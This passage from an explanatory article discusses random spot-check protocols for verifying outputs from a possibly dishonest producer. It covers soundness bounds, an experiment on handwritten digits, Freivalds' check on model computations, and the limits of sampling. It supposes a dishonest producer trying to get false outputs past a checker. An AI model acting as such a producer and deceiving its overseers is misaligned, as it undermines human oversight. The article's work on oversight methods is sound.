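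Guan and colleagues prove that the checker always accepts a correct output from an honest producer. A dishonest producer, even with unlimited computing power, can get a wrong output accepted at most one time in three. Five repetitions reduce this limit to 1/243, or about 0.4%. The number of judgements to check depends on how robust the computation is, not on its size. Unlike debate between two models, the method doesn't need an honest participant.

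It does need trustworthy judgements, because the proof treats them as correct by definition. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That removes individual slips, but a mistake most of them share would still pass.

The main experiment used the handwritten digits from the 2018 debate paper. A small classifier that sees six pixels of an image stood in for the human judge. The computation ran this classifier on up to 67 million random selections of six pixels and computed whether a majority of its verdicts favoured a particular digit. The checker needed 74 to 80 of these verdicts for an error probability below one in a trillion. With 67 million selections, checking took 12% as long as computing the majority directly, but it was slower with fewer than about seven million.

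At the largest sizes, the producer took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. Direct evaluation was unusually fast here because it only looked up stored verdicts. If each verdict required a large model or a person, the producer's extra calculations would matter less.

The experiment measured the resources the protocol used with an honest producer, but did not test whether the protocol resists cheating. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images on which the majority was already fairly robust, and did not count the resources needed to save and restore the producer's state. They note that a checker could have estimated this majority without a producer by sampling about as many verdicts. The protocol becomes necessary when later queries depend on earlier answers or when the computation does more with the answers than count them.

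### Tasks that allow such a bound

To use random checks, a supervisor needs a claim that is definitely true or false, a producer that has committed itself before the checks are drawn, and a set of checks that any false claim fails at a known rate. She must also be able to carry out those checks.

Random spot checks work best on large computations with exact rules, such as the matrix multiplications inside language models. A customer could use Freivalds' check to test whether a company ran the model it advertised, although this would not show that the model's answers are true. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that the customer would need access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or some other proof about them. *Maverick* explains that the check saves no work when a matrix is multiplied by a single column, because a new random test then takes about as much work as the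 multiplication.

Some claims become suitable for random spot checks if they allow a few errors. Suppose a model has compiled 10,000 references and claims that fewer than 5% are false. If the claim is wrong, a random sample of 90 references will include a false one at least 99% of the time. If only one reference in 1,000 is false, the list will pass all 90 checks about 91% of the time. Passing is good evidence about the list as a whole, but it doesn't establish that any particular reference is real.

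Random tests of a program work the same way. They can put an upper bound on how often it fails on typical inputs, but can't rule out a fault that only a rare input triggers. Zhang and colleagues exclude claims about a program's behaviour on every input, along with matters of taste, contested judgements and questions whose evidence is unavailable.

Long arguments in ordinary language are also poor candidates for spot checks. Error-correcting codes can spread a false step across the record of a formal computation, but this requires exact rules, which ordinary prose lacks. If one step in a 100-step argument is false, a reviewer who picks steps at random, with repeats allowed, would need 459 checks to reduce her chance of missing it to 1%, so she would do better to read all 100 steps.
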